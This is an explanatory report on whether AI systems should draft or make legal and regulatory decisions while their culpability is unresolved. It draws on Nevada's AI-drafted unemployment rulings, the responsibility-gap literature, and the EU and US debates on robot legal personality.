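# Whether robots should take part in legal and regulatory decisions while their culpability is unresolved

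## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Courts and public agencies in several countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to score defendants for risk, calculate debts to the state, select grants for cancellation, and draft rules and rulings. No legal system can currently find an AI guilty of anything. One argument against using AI this way is that an entity that cannot answer for a decision should not make it. Whether the argument works depends a good deal on what "answer for" and "make" mean.

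When Nevada refuses a claim for unemployment benefit and the claimant appeals, a referee (a state employee who does roughly the job of a judge) holds a hearing, takes evidence and issues a written decision within 30 days. In March 2026 the state's employment department was about to change how those decisions are written. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a Google-run tool would go through everything from the hearing, check it against Nevada law and produce a ruling in about five minutes, which the referee must then sign. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said both faults had since been fixed. The tool was in use by the time The Nevada Independent ran an opinion piece about it in 2026.

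Suppose one of those faults happens again. The tool misses a letter from the employer and drafts a refusal, the referee signs it, and someone whom the state owed several thousand dollars gets nothing. Who answers for that depends on what "answer" means, and the candidates are the tool, the referee, the department and Google.

### Blame, payment and explanation

In this report, a robot is any AI system that takes part in a decision, with or without a body. Lawyers often use the word more narrowly. *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, 2024) collects work on machines that act physically on the world, such as cars and surgical robots, because physical contact is the main reason safeguards are needed. The Nevada tool never touches anyone, but it can still leave someone unable to pay the rent. Most of what criminal lawyers have written about guilty robots also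 applies to it, because the difficulty lies more in the robot's mind than in its body.

Culpability means blameworthiness for a wrong. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*, and the capacity to have acted otherwise. Marta Bo, who writes on programmers in the Gless and Whalen-Bridge volume, assumes that an AI system can supply neither the mental element nor the conduct that a crime requires. Thomas Weigend, in a later chapter, adds that today's robots cannot make free decisions or connect a punishment with something they did earlier. The matter remains unresolved because a minority of scholars reject this test. Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder, whose theory Weigend discusses, argue that criminal law treats people as free by social convention, and that it could treat robots the same way once people come to expect lawful conduct from them. Weigend thinks this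 is unlikely, though hard to disprove because it is a claim about the future.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or repair it, and it can exist without blame. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of a tiger's keeper, who must pay for any harm the tiger does if it escapes, however good the cage was. Lawyers call this strict liability. Employers are similarly liable when a delivery driver hits a parked car on the usual round, but not when the driver has taken the truck to visit a friend.

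If a statute made the supplier of a drafting tool strictly liable for wrong drafts, Google would owe the claimant the lost benefit even if every engineer had worked carefully and the referee had read every page. The company would be liable even though nobody was culpable. Some countries go further and convict companies of crimes. This looks like blame without a blameworthy person, and critics object that a company has no conscience to appeal to. Weigend would extend such convictions to harm done by a company's robots only if people acting for the company were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling them.

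Accountability is a standing duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Sewell has that duty towards the state's legislators, two of whom have publicly criticised the project. Answerability is the part of accountability that requires giving one's own reasons to the person affected. Sewell cannot do that for a ruling he never saw, but the referee can if the reasons in the ruling are hers. If she signed a draft without working through it, the claimant receives reasons that no person held.

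Ordinary people separate these notions less sharply than lawyers do. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two surveys of 200 people each, based on real bail cases from Florida in which either a human or an AI system gave the advice or made the decision. Participants blamed the AI about as much as the human for the same task, and held it about as liable to compensate the victims. They wanted both to justify themselves, but assigned duties and authority more readily to the human. The results suggest that the public will blame a machine even though it can neither feel blame nor pay compensation, but participants were judging strangers' cases, so their answers may not predict how an actual claimant would feel.

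### How large a part the machine has

Engineers treat automation as a matter of degree. One scale, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything without human input. Five levels are enough for legal and regulatory decisions.

| Degree | What the machine does | What remains for a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieving | Finds and orders facts, documents or law | Weighing them and deciding |
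| Recommending | Proposes an outcome or a score | Accepting or rejecting it, and writing the reasons |
| Drafting | Writes the decision together with its reasons | Adopting, changing or refusing the text |
| Deciding subject to review | Issues a decision that stands unless someone steps in | Catching errors afterwards |
| Deciding alone | Issues a decision that no person routinely checks | Hearing a complaint, if the law allows one |

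Utah's unemployment office is near the top of the table. *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), a press release from the supplier, Novatio Solutions, describes a tool that collects claimants' answers to questions and turns them into summaries and timelines. Human adjudicators make the decisions. The tool still has some influence, since a fact may be missing from the file if the tool's questions don't cover it. The release also mentions "relevant legal insights", which sounds like a step towards making recommendations.

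Nevada is harder to place. In Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for an award, the tool offers summaries and recommendations while referees keep "full authority and accountability". In the news report it issues a ruling that needs a signature. The difference matters, because a referee who receives a recommendation still has to find reasons for it, and one who receives a draft has them already. (The award entry also claims a cut of up to 75 percent in decision times. It predates the roll-out, so that figure can hardly come from ordinary use.)

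A system's official degree of participation in a decision can differ from its real one. Advisory use means that the system informs a decision made by a person who has the time, knowledge and power to decide otherwise. Delegation means that the system's output settles the matter, either openly or because nobody effectively reviews it. A drafting tool can be used in either way, depending partly on how much time the person has to review its drafts.

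According to Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases*, the old process took three hours on average. Drafting now takes five minutes, and the department estimates that review takes another 10 to 30. Some of the time saved is typing, but the rest must be time the referee used to spend on the file. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) mentions scholars' worry that staff will feel pressured to approve drafts hastily, and Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told The Nevada Independent that reviewers could trust the tool too much. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking "automation bias." Both warnings are predictions for now, because neither is based on data from Nevada's referees.

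It also matters whether the decision is legal or regulatory. In a legal decision, a judge or someone in a judge's position settles a particular case by hearing the parties, finding the facts and applying the law. In a regulatory decision, an agency makes a rule, grants or refuses something, or imposes a penalty. The Nevada claimant faces both kinds. The first refusal was regulatory, while the appeal resembles a court case even though it takes place inside the agency. A legal decision at least involves a party who is present and is owed reasons. But a rule binds people who never had a hearing, and a mistake in a machine-drafted rule could affect thousands of them before anyone had a chance to complain.

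### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The phrase "responsibility gap" goes back to 2004, when Matthias asked in *The responsibility gap* who could fairly take the blame for a machine that learns. He starts from the premise that people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it (the knowledge condition) and can freely decide to act and choose among alternatives (the control condition).

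It is easy to say who is responsible when an ordinary machine causes harm. The operating manual sets out what the machine will do, and an operator who relies on it takes over control from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Learning machines disrupt this handover, because no manual can list what they will do. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that remembers which kinds of terrain were easy to cross and one day drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience gathered on Mars. So neither had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for the class of cases in which nobody controls the machine's actions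 well enough to take responsibility for them. Other philosophers dispute that the gap exists.

Even on its own terms, the argument does not cover every computer, and this limit matters for courts and agencies. An older rule-based system stores its knowledge as explicit statements that a person can inspect and correct, so if a fixed formula miscalculates a debt, a person made the mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights, and people can judge it only by testing how it behaves. The Nevada tool runs on one of Google's AI models, so it is presumably a neural network.

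Matthias thinks testing does not close the gap either. Nevada's contract requires that state workers find the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. Matthias considers a similar figure for elevators and replies that a statistic cannot rule out an individual error, so it does not settle who is responsible for one. That seems right about an individual ruling, but a department that expects as many as one wrong draft in ten has both knowledge and control of its decision to use the tool. Matthias grants something like this about a manufacturer who sells learning elevators without a proper warning, and he sets it aside as a different point, though it looks like the main point for a public agency.

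Matthias also assumes that society cannot do without these machines. His examples include planetary exploration and cancer diagnosis in places that have no senior pathologist. In a footnote he dismisses the idea of having a human expert check each diagnosis, because if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. Nevada does have the experts. Its referees decided appeals before the tool existed, so the state could do without it, even though Matthias calls giving up such machines unrealistic.

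Nevada keeps the referee and adds the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how putting a person next to the system, a seemingly obvious way to close the gap, can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over, and so protects the system.

Elish's first case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, wrongly concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish says plainly that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the public story overlooked the designers who had left out the gauge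 and the managers who had tolerated a faulty filter for weeks.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. As Bo recounts in the Gless and Whalen-Bridge volume, federal investigators found failings by both the safety driver and Uber. The criminal investigation of Uber ended in March 2019, and prosecutors later charged the driver.

A gap leaves nobody to blame for a harm, while a crumple zone puts the blame on the wrong person. Nevada would risk a gap if it removed the referee. If it keeps her mainly for her signature, "full authority and accountability" means she will take the blame for a draft she had half an hour to check. Nevada avoids both problems only if she has real control, which takes time. State senator Skip Daly doubted the promised efficiency for much the same reason, since people still have to review the machine's work.

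### Five points of comparison

This report compares the cases below on five points, including how large a part the machine played and who was officially responsible. Those two are already clear for Nevada, where the tool writes drafts and the referee is officially responsible.

The third point is how the people affected could challenge the outcome. A Nevada claimant can go on to court, but Fordham IPLJ points out that a district court may not substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so an error the referee misses could be hard to undo. The department does not need claimants' consent to use the tool, and some claimants may never learn that a machine produced a draft they could object to. The fourth is who bears the consequences. In the imagined case above, it is the claimant, who goes without the money for as long as the mistake stands.

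The fifth point, and the hardest to establish from outside, is whether the human review was real. One rough test is how often the reviewer disagrees. If Nevada's tool only just meets its contract, referees who read carefully should correct or refuse about one draft in ten. A rate near zero would mean that either the tool is much better than the contract requires or the referees have stopped checking.

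## The argument that decision-makers must be able to answer for their decisions

The case against letting AI systems decide legal and regulatory matters has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Legal power over people requires someone who can answer for its use.
2. Present AI systems cannot answer for a decision or be culpable for it.
3. Delegating decisions to them weakens the answerability of the people around them.
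4. So AI systems should not make such decisions until someone solves this problem.

The first two premises apply only to whoever holds the power to decide. A tool that only finds documents for the Nevada referee has no power over the claimant, so these premises don't rule it out, even though it can't answer for what it does. An argument for keeping AI out of the process altogether has to rely on the third premise, which is a claim about how people behave at work and could be true in one office and false in another.

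### Who has to answer

"Someone" in the first premise is ambiguous. It could mean that some person, such as the director who bought the software, must answer for how an institution uses its power. Hardly anyone disagrees with that, but a fully automated appeals office with a conscientious director would satisfy it. It could also mean that whoever or whatever decides a case must be able to answer for that decision. This stronger reading excludes the machine, but it needs a defence, because a claimant who gets the correct ruling might not care what produced it.

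In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) defends something close to the stronger reading. He asks whether AI could replace appeal judges and still serve the rule of law. He understands the rule of law narrowly, as requiring that laws be general, public, clear and stable, and that officials apply the laws they have announced. He thinks these requirements mainly protect people's capacity to step back from their inclinations, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on their own judgment. People can plan around a law only if officials later apply it.

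Tasioulas begins with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors treat slaves by trial and error and explain nothing, while the doctor of free citizens discusses the illness with the patient and prescribes nothing without consent. He likens the slave doctor to a machine-learning system trained on a large amount of data. Both patients may recover, but only the free one understands the treatment and takes part in it.

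On this account, a human judge commits herself to the law, to applying it faithfully, and to her ruling as what the law requires in this case. She could have refused any of these commitments, so she can stand behind the ruling when the loser challenges it. Tasioulas thinks her ability to do this is valuable in itself and partly explains why people want their day in court even when they expect to lose. He also values what he calls reciprocity. The judge and the litigant guide their conduct by the same law, and at a trial each treats the other as able to reason about it.

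There is little evidence that litigants care about this. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even if a human might make more errors. Dhami herself prefers the algorithm. Judges seem to agree with the offenders. In her *Commentary On John Tasioulas*, presented at the Australian Academy of Law's *What's Wrong With AI Judges?* (2025), Justice Kristina Stern found that his analysis matched many judges' intuitions about their work, though judges have an obvious interest in the answer. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* raises the possibility that the public's preference for human decisions will fade.

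A supporter of automation can reply that a person always answers in the end, because somebody chose the system, its training data and the cases it would handle. Tasioulas accepts this and calls it vitally important, but he thinks answering for a system is different from answering for a decision. Sewell, for example, can defend Nevada's tool but not a ruling he never saw. It is less clear how much this difference should count against a faster or more accurate process. Tasioulas leaves that open, and he does not claim that values of this kind rule out AI judges in every context.

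### Judges who could be judged

The American criminal jury is a problem for the stronger reading, that legal power always requires a decision-maker who can explain the decision. Jurors normally give no reasons for their verdict, and nobody holds them to account for an honest mistake, so this requirement would rule out juries.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgment on the grounds of democratic equality, which they think requires that people who make decisions also be liable to be affected by such decisions. They do not rely on the argument that humans catch machines' errors, because they expect it to weaken as the machines improve. Their main example is the jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could later be a defendant herself. A machine cannot go to prison, so Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would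 allow robot judges once the legal system has robot defendants.

Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* that judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States make law, because later courts must follow their rulings. Lawmakers who live under their own rules have a practical advantage. They feel it when a rule is unjust, and they see how it works day to day. A machine that set precedents would have to rely on other people's complaints to learn this.

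Real officials meet the ideal only loosely. A Nevada referee could lose her job and claim unemployment benefit, but an immigration judge who is a citizen will never face deportation. *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) argues that role-reversibility serves further ends that AI judges might achieve in another way, so it may be necessary for human judges but not for machines. If its purpose is to stop judges from imposing on others what they would not accept for themselves, a machine may not need that restraint, because it has no privileges of its own to protect.

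Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy could not be automated in principle. The claim about automation may be too strong. Tasioulas notes that sentencing guidelines can make an offender's repentance a ground for leniency, and a machine could apply such a guideline, although someone would have to judge whether the repentance was sincere. Mercy also matters much more when setting a prison sentence than when deciding whether a benefits claimant resigned or was laid off. Role-reversibility is therefore a good reason to keep people in charge of criminal punishment, but a weaker reason to keep them in charge of decisions about benefits and permits.

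### Whether there should be a right to a human decision

European data protection law already contains a limited right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers several possible justifications for a general right: accuracy across the whole population, the affected person's interest in taking part and in having reasons given, defects in how a machine decides, such as a possible failure to treat people as individuals, and harm to others. He finds that none of them supports a general right.

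He thinks machine decisions are feasible only where cases are numerous and past data allow good predictions. His argument therefore covers welfare, bail and sentencing but excludes many matters that now go to trial. In the areas it covers, he would usually replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision," which people could enforce in court. Roughly, a system is well calibrated if its predictions match what happens. If it gives a hundred defendants a 30 percent risk of missing their hearing, about thirty of them should miss it.

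Calibration is a property of a system over many cases, so Huq's substitute does not give a wrongly refused claimant what Tasioulas describes. But Huq does show that the stronger reading is too strong as a general rule, and one of his examples suggests a better reading. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost federal housing assistance as a result. The mistake came to light because one conscientious person looked into it after the machine had decided. Huq himself thinks the debate is about when people are involved rather than whether they are.

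In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) similarly concludes that the European right has failed at every purpose it could serve, from accuracy to dignity. He recommends involving people before, after and above the automated decision, where they can frame and contest it.

The first premise is more plausible if it is revised to say that anyone who contests a decision must be able to get a fresh one from a person who examines the case and gives her own reasons, even if a machine decided first. Valvoda and colleagues describe a similar proposal, in which software replaces the lower courts and human judges hear the appeals. The drawback is that people who never appeal get no answer from anyone. Under the revised premise, a machine could perhaps issue Nevada's first refusals, but the referee would have to decide the appeal herself, and the appeal is where Nevada uses its tool.

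### Whether the machine's own reasons count

Weigend's argument that today's robots cannot be guilty supports the part of the second premise about culpability. Answering for a decision seems easier for a machine than being culpable for it, since the Nevada tool writes out reasons for every draft. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas discusses, would accept an AI judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its opinions as persuasive as those of human judges. He requires only that the reasons support the decision, not that they produced it.

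Tasioulas objects that a justification written afterwards has little value if it played no part in causing the decision. He describes an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and did so by checking for snow. Another system, Lex Machina, reportedly predicts the winners of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. If Lex Machina decided cases and a language model wrote the opinions, each opinion might state patent law correctly, but the patent holder might have lost because of who her lawyers were.

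Tasioulas admits that human judges rationalise too, but replies that a human judge might at least live up to the ideal, so litigants have something to hope for. That does little for a litigant whose judge falls short, but the premise does not depend on this reply. An older rule-based program might apply the law and display the rules that produced the result. Tasioulas thinks it would still not be answerable, because it never committed itself to those rules and could not have declined to. If he is right, better explanations would make machines easier to check but would not make them answerable.

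### What delegation does to the people nearby

The third premise is that people answer less well for their decisions once a machine does part of their work. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) quotes Todd Feathers's description of the Nevada plan. A referee who agrees with the tool signs and issues the decision, but if the referee disagrees and revises the document, the department investigates the discrepancy. The investigation may be meant only to improve the tool, which would be sensible. Even so, disagreeing takes more work and starts an inquiry, which gives a tired referee a reason to agree.

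In a 2021 paper, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into at least four. A culpability gap means no person deserves the blame for a harm. A moral accountability gap arises when people who work with a system can no longer explain their own actions to each other or to those affected. A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get officials to explain what an agency did. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who design or use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm.

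A referee who signs a draft she hasn't worked through, whether by choice or for lack of time, creates a moral accountability gap. If the department cannot explain why the tool keeps missing a type of document, there is also a public accountability gap. Neither gap has much to do with blame, since the state could discipline the referee without getting any closer to an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also hold that such gaps have organisational and legal causes as well as technical ones, so an agency can produce them with quite simple software.

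In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that as robots cause more of the harm people suffer, people will look for a wrongdoer who deserves to be punished and find nobody suitable. People already look for such a wrongdoer when they are harmed, and many philosophers think they are right to. Danaher thinks this gap will be much harder to close than gaps in liability, because paying victims from an insurance fund does not provide anyone who deserves punishment.

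Some evidence supports the psychological half of this. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) gave 3,315 US residents stories in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm in medicine or war. On a four-point scale starting at zero, participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. They wanted to punish the machines to some extent even though they rated them as barely aware of what they had done (0.54, against 1.92 for humans) and, on the whole, did not think that punishing a machine would achieve retribution or deterrence. They also thought that others connected with the machine, such as its manufacturer, deserved punishment. Danaher could reply that these others may not deserve it. But then the practical danger is more that the wrong person will be punished than that no one will be,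 which is the problem Elish describes as a crumple zone.

Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, questions whether the desire for retribution deserves so much respect. He argues that the source of retributive intuitions gives no reason to trust them (a debunking argument). If he is right, people should learn to control the desire instead of designing institutions around it. Even if he is wrong, the retribution gap is a poor objection to the Nevada tool, because a claimant who wrongly loses her benefit mostly wants the money and an explanation. The desire to see someone punished matters more when a machine's mistake sends a person to prison.

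### Replies that deny or close the gap

Lima and colleagues summarise several philosophers who deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard holds that responsibility takes several forms and is flexible enough to cover new technology, so the lack of one kind of blame does not leave a gap. Deborah Johnson argues that gaps will appear only if designers choose to allow them, and that designers should take responsibility for what they make. Henrik Sætra holds that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to deploy it.

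This reply is very strong when applied to a public agency such as Nevada's, which chose its tool knowing that some drafts would be wrong. Someone could be responsible for the lost benefit, so the most dramatic version of the third premise is false. The reply does not defeat Tasioulas's argument, because he says explicitly that his complaint is not really about a gap in responsibility. Even if an official were responsible for every error, the claimant could still be given no reasons by anyone who had considered her case.

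A related proposal is to name in advance an official who will answer for whatever the system does. The best-known objection comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats Sparrow's paper as the fullest statement of the worry that nobody would be left to punish. In a passage quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), Sparrow grants that an army could insist on holding the commanding officer responsible, but the officer would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control."

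Sparrow's objection works against blame but is much weaker against liability, since the law already makes a tiger's keeper pay whether or not he could have controlled the tiger. An agency head can also refuse to use the tool, which a soldier under orders may not be able to do. So a state can fairly settle in advance who will compensate the claimant and who will explain the system to legislators, but it cannot settle in advance why she lost. An official who studies each file closely enough to supply that reason is making the decision, with the machine's output serving only as advice.

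### Companies and agencies as decision-makers

Companies have no minds, yet they refuse insurance claims, dismiss workers and close bank accounts. Public agencies have no minds either, including Nevada's employment department, which initially refused the benefit. If an entity needed a conscience to make decisions, the department would have had no right to make this one, and few people would accept that.

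The law already lets institutions exercise power although they have no minds, so a machine's inability to have a guilty mind is not, on its own, a reason to keep it from doing so. The requirement that decision-makers be able to answer for their decisions still stands, because institutions act through people. A court can summon the official who refused a claim and ask her why. A board may reach a decision by majority vote when no two members agree on the reasons, but each member can state their own. An insurer whose staff passed on a model's refusals without being able to explain any of them would fail this requirement, as a robot judge would.

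Rule-making makes the comparison harder. Valvoda and colleagues describe a proposal in which a few human policymakers set goals, such as cutting traffic accidents by 40 percent, and AI models then write and apply the rules. A minister could defend the 40 percent target, but a driver fined under one of the rules would want to know why that rule exists, and nobody may ever have considered that question. A bill usually has a drafter and a sponsor whom a committee can question, even when legislators vote for it without reading it.

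### From taking part to deciding

The revised first premise and the answerability half of the second support the limited conclusion that an AI system should not have the final say when someone contests a decision about her. They do not support a ban on AI systems taking part. Valvoda and colleagues consider lawyers' work safer to automate than judges' because a lawyer only has to persuade someone else. A machine's summary or recommendation is similar, as long as the person who reads it is free to disagree with it. The comparison fits the Nevada draft less well, because a lawyer's brief normally comes with an opposing one and the referee gets only a single draft.

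For tools like that, the argument depends on the third premise, which holds only if reviewers really stop deciding. More time per file, or a rule that the referee write down her view before seeing the draft, might prevent that. If neither did, the tool would be deciding appeals whatever its official role, and the narrower conclusion would apply to it.

The wait "until someone solves this problem" could be long. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would wait for robot defendants. Tasioulas doubts that even the general-purpose AI some researchers expect would have the kind of autonomy needed to answer for a decision. Meanwhile, he cites court backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and a person who waits ten years for a hearing has no one answering to them either. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that refusing to use language technology in law could be a moral failure, like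 withholding a new medical treatment. This is a serious reason to let machines search, translate and summarise, but a weaker reason to let them decide, at least until courts have tried reducing the clerical work of the judges they already have.

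## The European proposal to give robots legal personality

A company can own property, sign contracts and be sued because statutes give it legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that some robots might one day have legal personality too. Whether this would help resolve their culpability depends on what they would be responsible for as legal persons.

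### What Parliament asked for

In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament accepted that existing rules worked when a harm could be traced to a manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. But it feared that someone harmed by a robot that learns might find no one who had to pay, a worry close to Matthias's.

The European Parliament can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose laws, but cannot propose them itself. In paragraph 59 of its resolution, it asked the Commission to study six options. Five concerned insurance and compensation: compulsory insurance like that for cars, a compensation fund for uninsured damage, limited liability for makers and users who paid into a fund, a choice between one general fund and several, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth, paragraph 59(f), would make at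 least the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause." Parliament meant this for the long run, and wrote elsewhere in the resolution that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot."

Suppose a delivery robot hits a cyclist and causes her €300,000 of damage. Without electronic personality for the robot, she has to find a maker, owner or user who is liable, but with it she could sue the robot and be paid from its fund. If the fund held only €100,000, she would be €200,000 short unless she could also sue the maker, and paragraph 59(f) leaves open whether she could. Parliament insisted that victims' damages for anything except harm to property should not be reduced just because a non-human caused the harm. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the option of limited liability, which would cap what makers owe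 without giving any robot legal personality.

The proposal would probably not have covered most of the systems that courts and agencies use. Parliament's list of features for a "smart robot" included "at least a minor physical support", and Nevada's drafting tool has no body.

### The open letter and what came after

Nathalie Nevejans, a French law scholar, wrote an open letter to the European Commission arguing that the EU should avoid creating an "electronic person", a legal status for robots, and appealed for signatures in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*. The letter had more than 150 signatories from 14 countries when it went out in April 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018), and 257 by June, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018).

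The signatories feared that the new status would let manufacturers avoid responsibility. They called it "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018) and thought Parliament had overestimated what robots can do. According to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, they blamed this on "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how they learn.

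They rejected three legal models for the new status. A robot with the legal status of a human would acquire human rights. One with the status of a company would need people to represent and direct it. A trust, in which one party manages property for another, would need a human trustee. The first objection is weak, because Parliament had proposed a duty to pay, and a company can owe money without having a right to dignity. The other two are stronger, because someone would have to manage the robot's money and instruct its lawyers, and that person would be much like the owner, whom the law could have held liable without the new status.

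The Commission never proposed electronic personality. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that such a status was unnecessary, since the law could attribute harm caused by even fully autonomous technology to existing persons. Parliament changed course in October 2020, when it asked for new liability rules for the operators of AI systems and stated that such systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

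In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which kept humans and companies as the only possible defendants and tried to make them easier to sue. The directive would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If a claimant proved that a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it, and it did so later that year.

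The main remaining measure at European level is a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software as well as defective objects, which helps the cyclist but not someone who only loses money, such as a claimant who loses a benefit because of a faulty program. The withdrawn directive would have covered any kind of damage that national fault rules recognise, so its withdrawal matters more for administrative decisions than for traffic accidents.

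### American laws against AI personality

Several US states have gone further than the letter's signatories asked and banned AI personality (usually called "personhood" in the US) in advance. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary from 1 September, lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as the four states with such laws. Legislators have introduced bills in twelve states since 2022. Tennessee's law is the latest of the four, and it passed the Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but the September commentary does not list Oklahoma.

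The early laws had little to do with AI. Idaho's sponsors were mostly worried about rights for animals and nature, and the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* bars governmental entities from recognising personhood in AI, plants, bodies of water or the weather. Newer bills address AI directly. Fox News reported that Missouri's would also keep AI systems out of corporate roles.

Some sponsors give religious reasons, while others share the fear behind the European letter. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) quotes Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill and thinks an AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He wants to stop companies from blaming the AI when, for example, a self-driving car crashes.

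A ban probably does not do this. AI systems have no rights or duties under current American law, so a ban has little immediate effect, though it does stop judges from recognising AI personality later. The essay *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds that the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm, and that a ban does not sharpen companies' accountability. Random Length News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025) describes California's Assembly Bill 316, which stops developers from defending a lawsuit by claiming that their AI acted autonomously. The bill seems better aimed than a ban because it works whatever status the AI has.

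The bans also don't keep AI out of public decisions. Utah bars its government from treating an AI as a person, but its unemployment office can still use one to summarise claims, and the law's section on personhood would not stop an agency from letting the AI decide them.

### Owing damages and being guilty

Paragraph 59(f) was about civil liability, which does not require blame. If the EU had created electronic persons, the cyclist might have received compensation, but the robot would have been no more blameworthy.

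Criminal guilt usually requires a voluntary act, a mental element such as intention or negligence, and the capacity to understand that the act was wrong and to hold back from it. A sleepwalker who breaks a window does not act voluntarily, and someone who picks up the wrong suitcase by mistake lacks the intention that theft requires. A five-year-old who hits his sister on purpose meets the first two requirements but lacks the necessary capacity.

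A machine might come close to satisfying the mental element, because courts infer intention from conduct. An AI agent that finds one database locked and tries another behaves as if it intends to get the data. Most of the dispute is about the third requirement.

In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, a 2016 article, Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend argue that today's robots are not suited to punishment because they cannot conceive of themselves as morally responsible or understand retributive punishment. In their view, the people around a robot can still be guilty. Anyone who knowingly uses a robot to hurt someone commits an intentional crime, and anyone who releases a self-teaching robot among people can foresee that it may get out of control. Because many robots are useful, however, the three would convict operators of negligence only for failing to take reasonable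 measures against the risk.

In their 2019 article *Guilty Robots?*, Simmler and Markwalder treat guilt as something society ascribes and punishes in order to keep its norms stable. A driver who deliberately runs a red light challenges the rule, and convicting her confirms that it still holds. A broken traffic light can cause the same crash, but it doesn't challenge any rule, so people repair it. People currently treat robots like the traffic light, but on this account the way robots are built doesn't permanently rule out guilt. A robot could be guilty if people came to see its misconduct as defiance.

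Ying Hu's *Robot Criminals*, also from 2019, sets conditions for criminal liability that an engineer could try to build a robot to meet. The robot must be able to make moral decisions, explain them to humans, and act without immediate human supervision. Hu argues that convicting such a robot would express society's censure, might ease the victims' distress, and could help investigators find guilty people. Hu insists that the conviction would not excuse the robot's manufacturer, trainer or owner.

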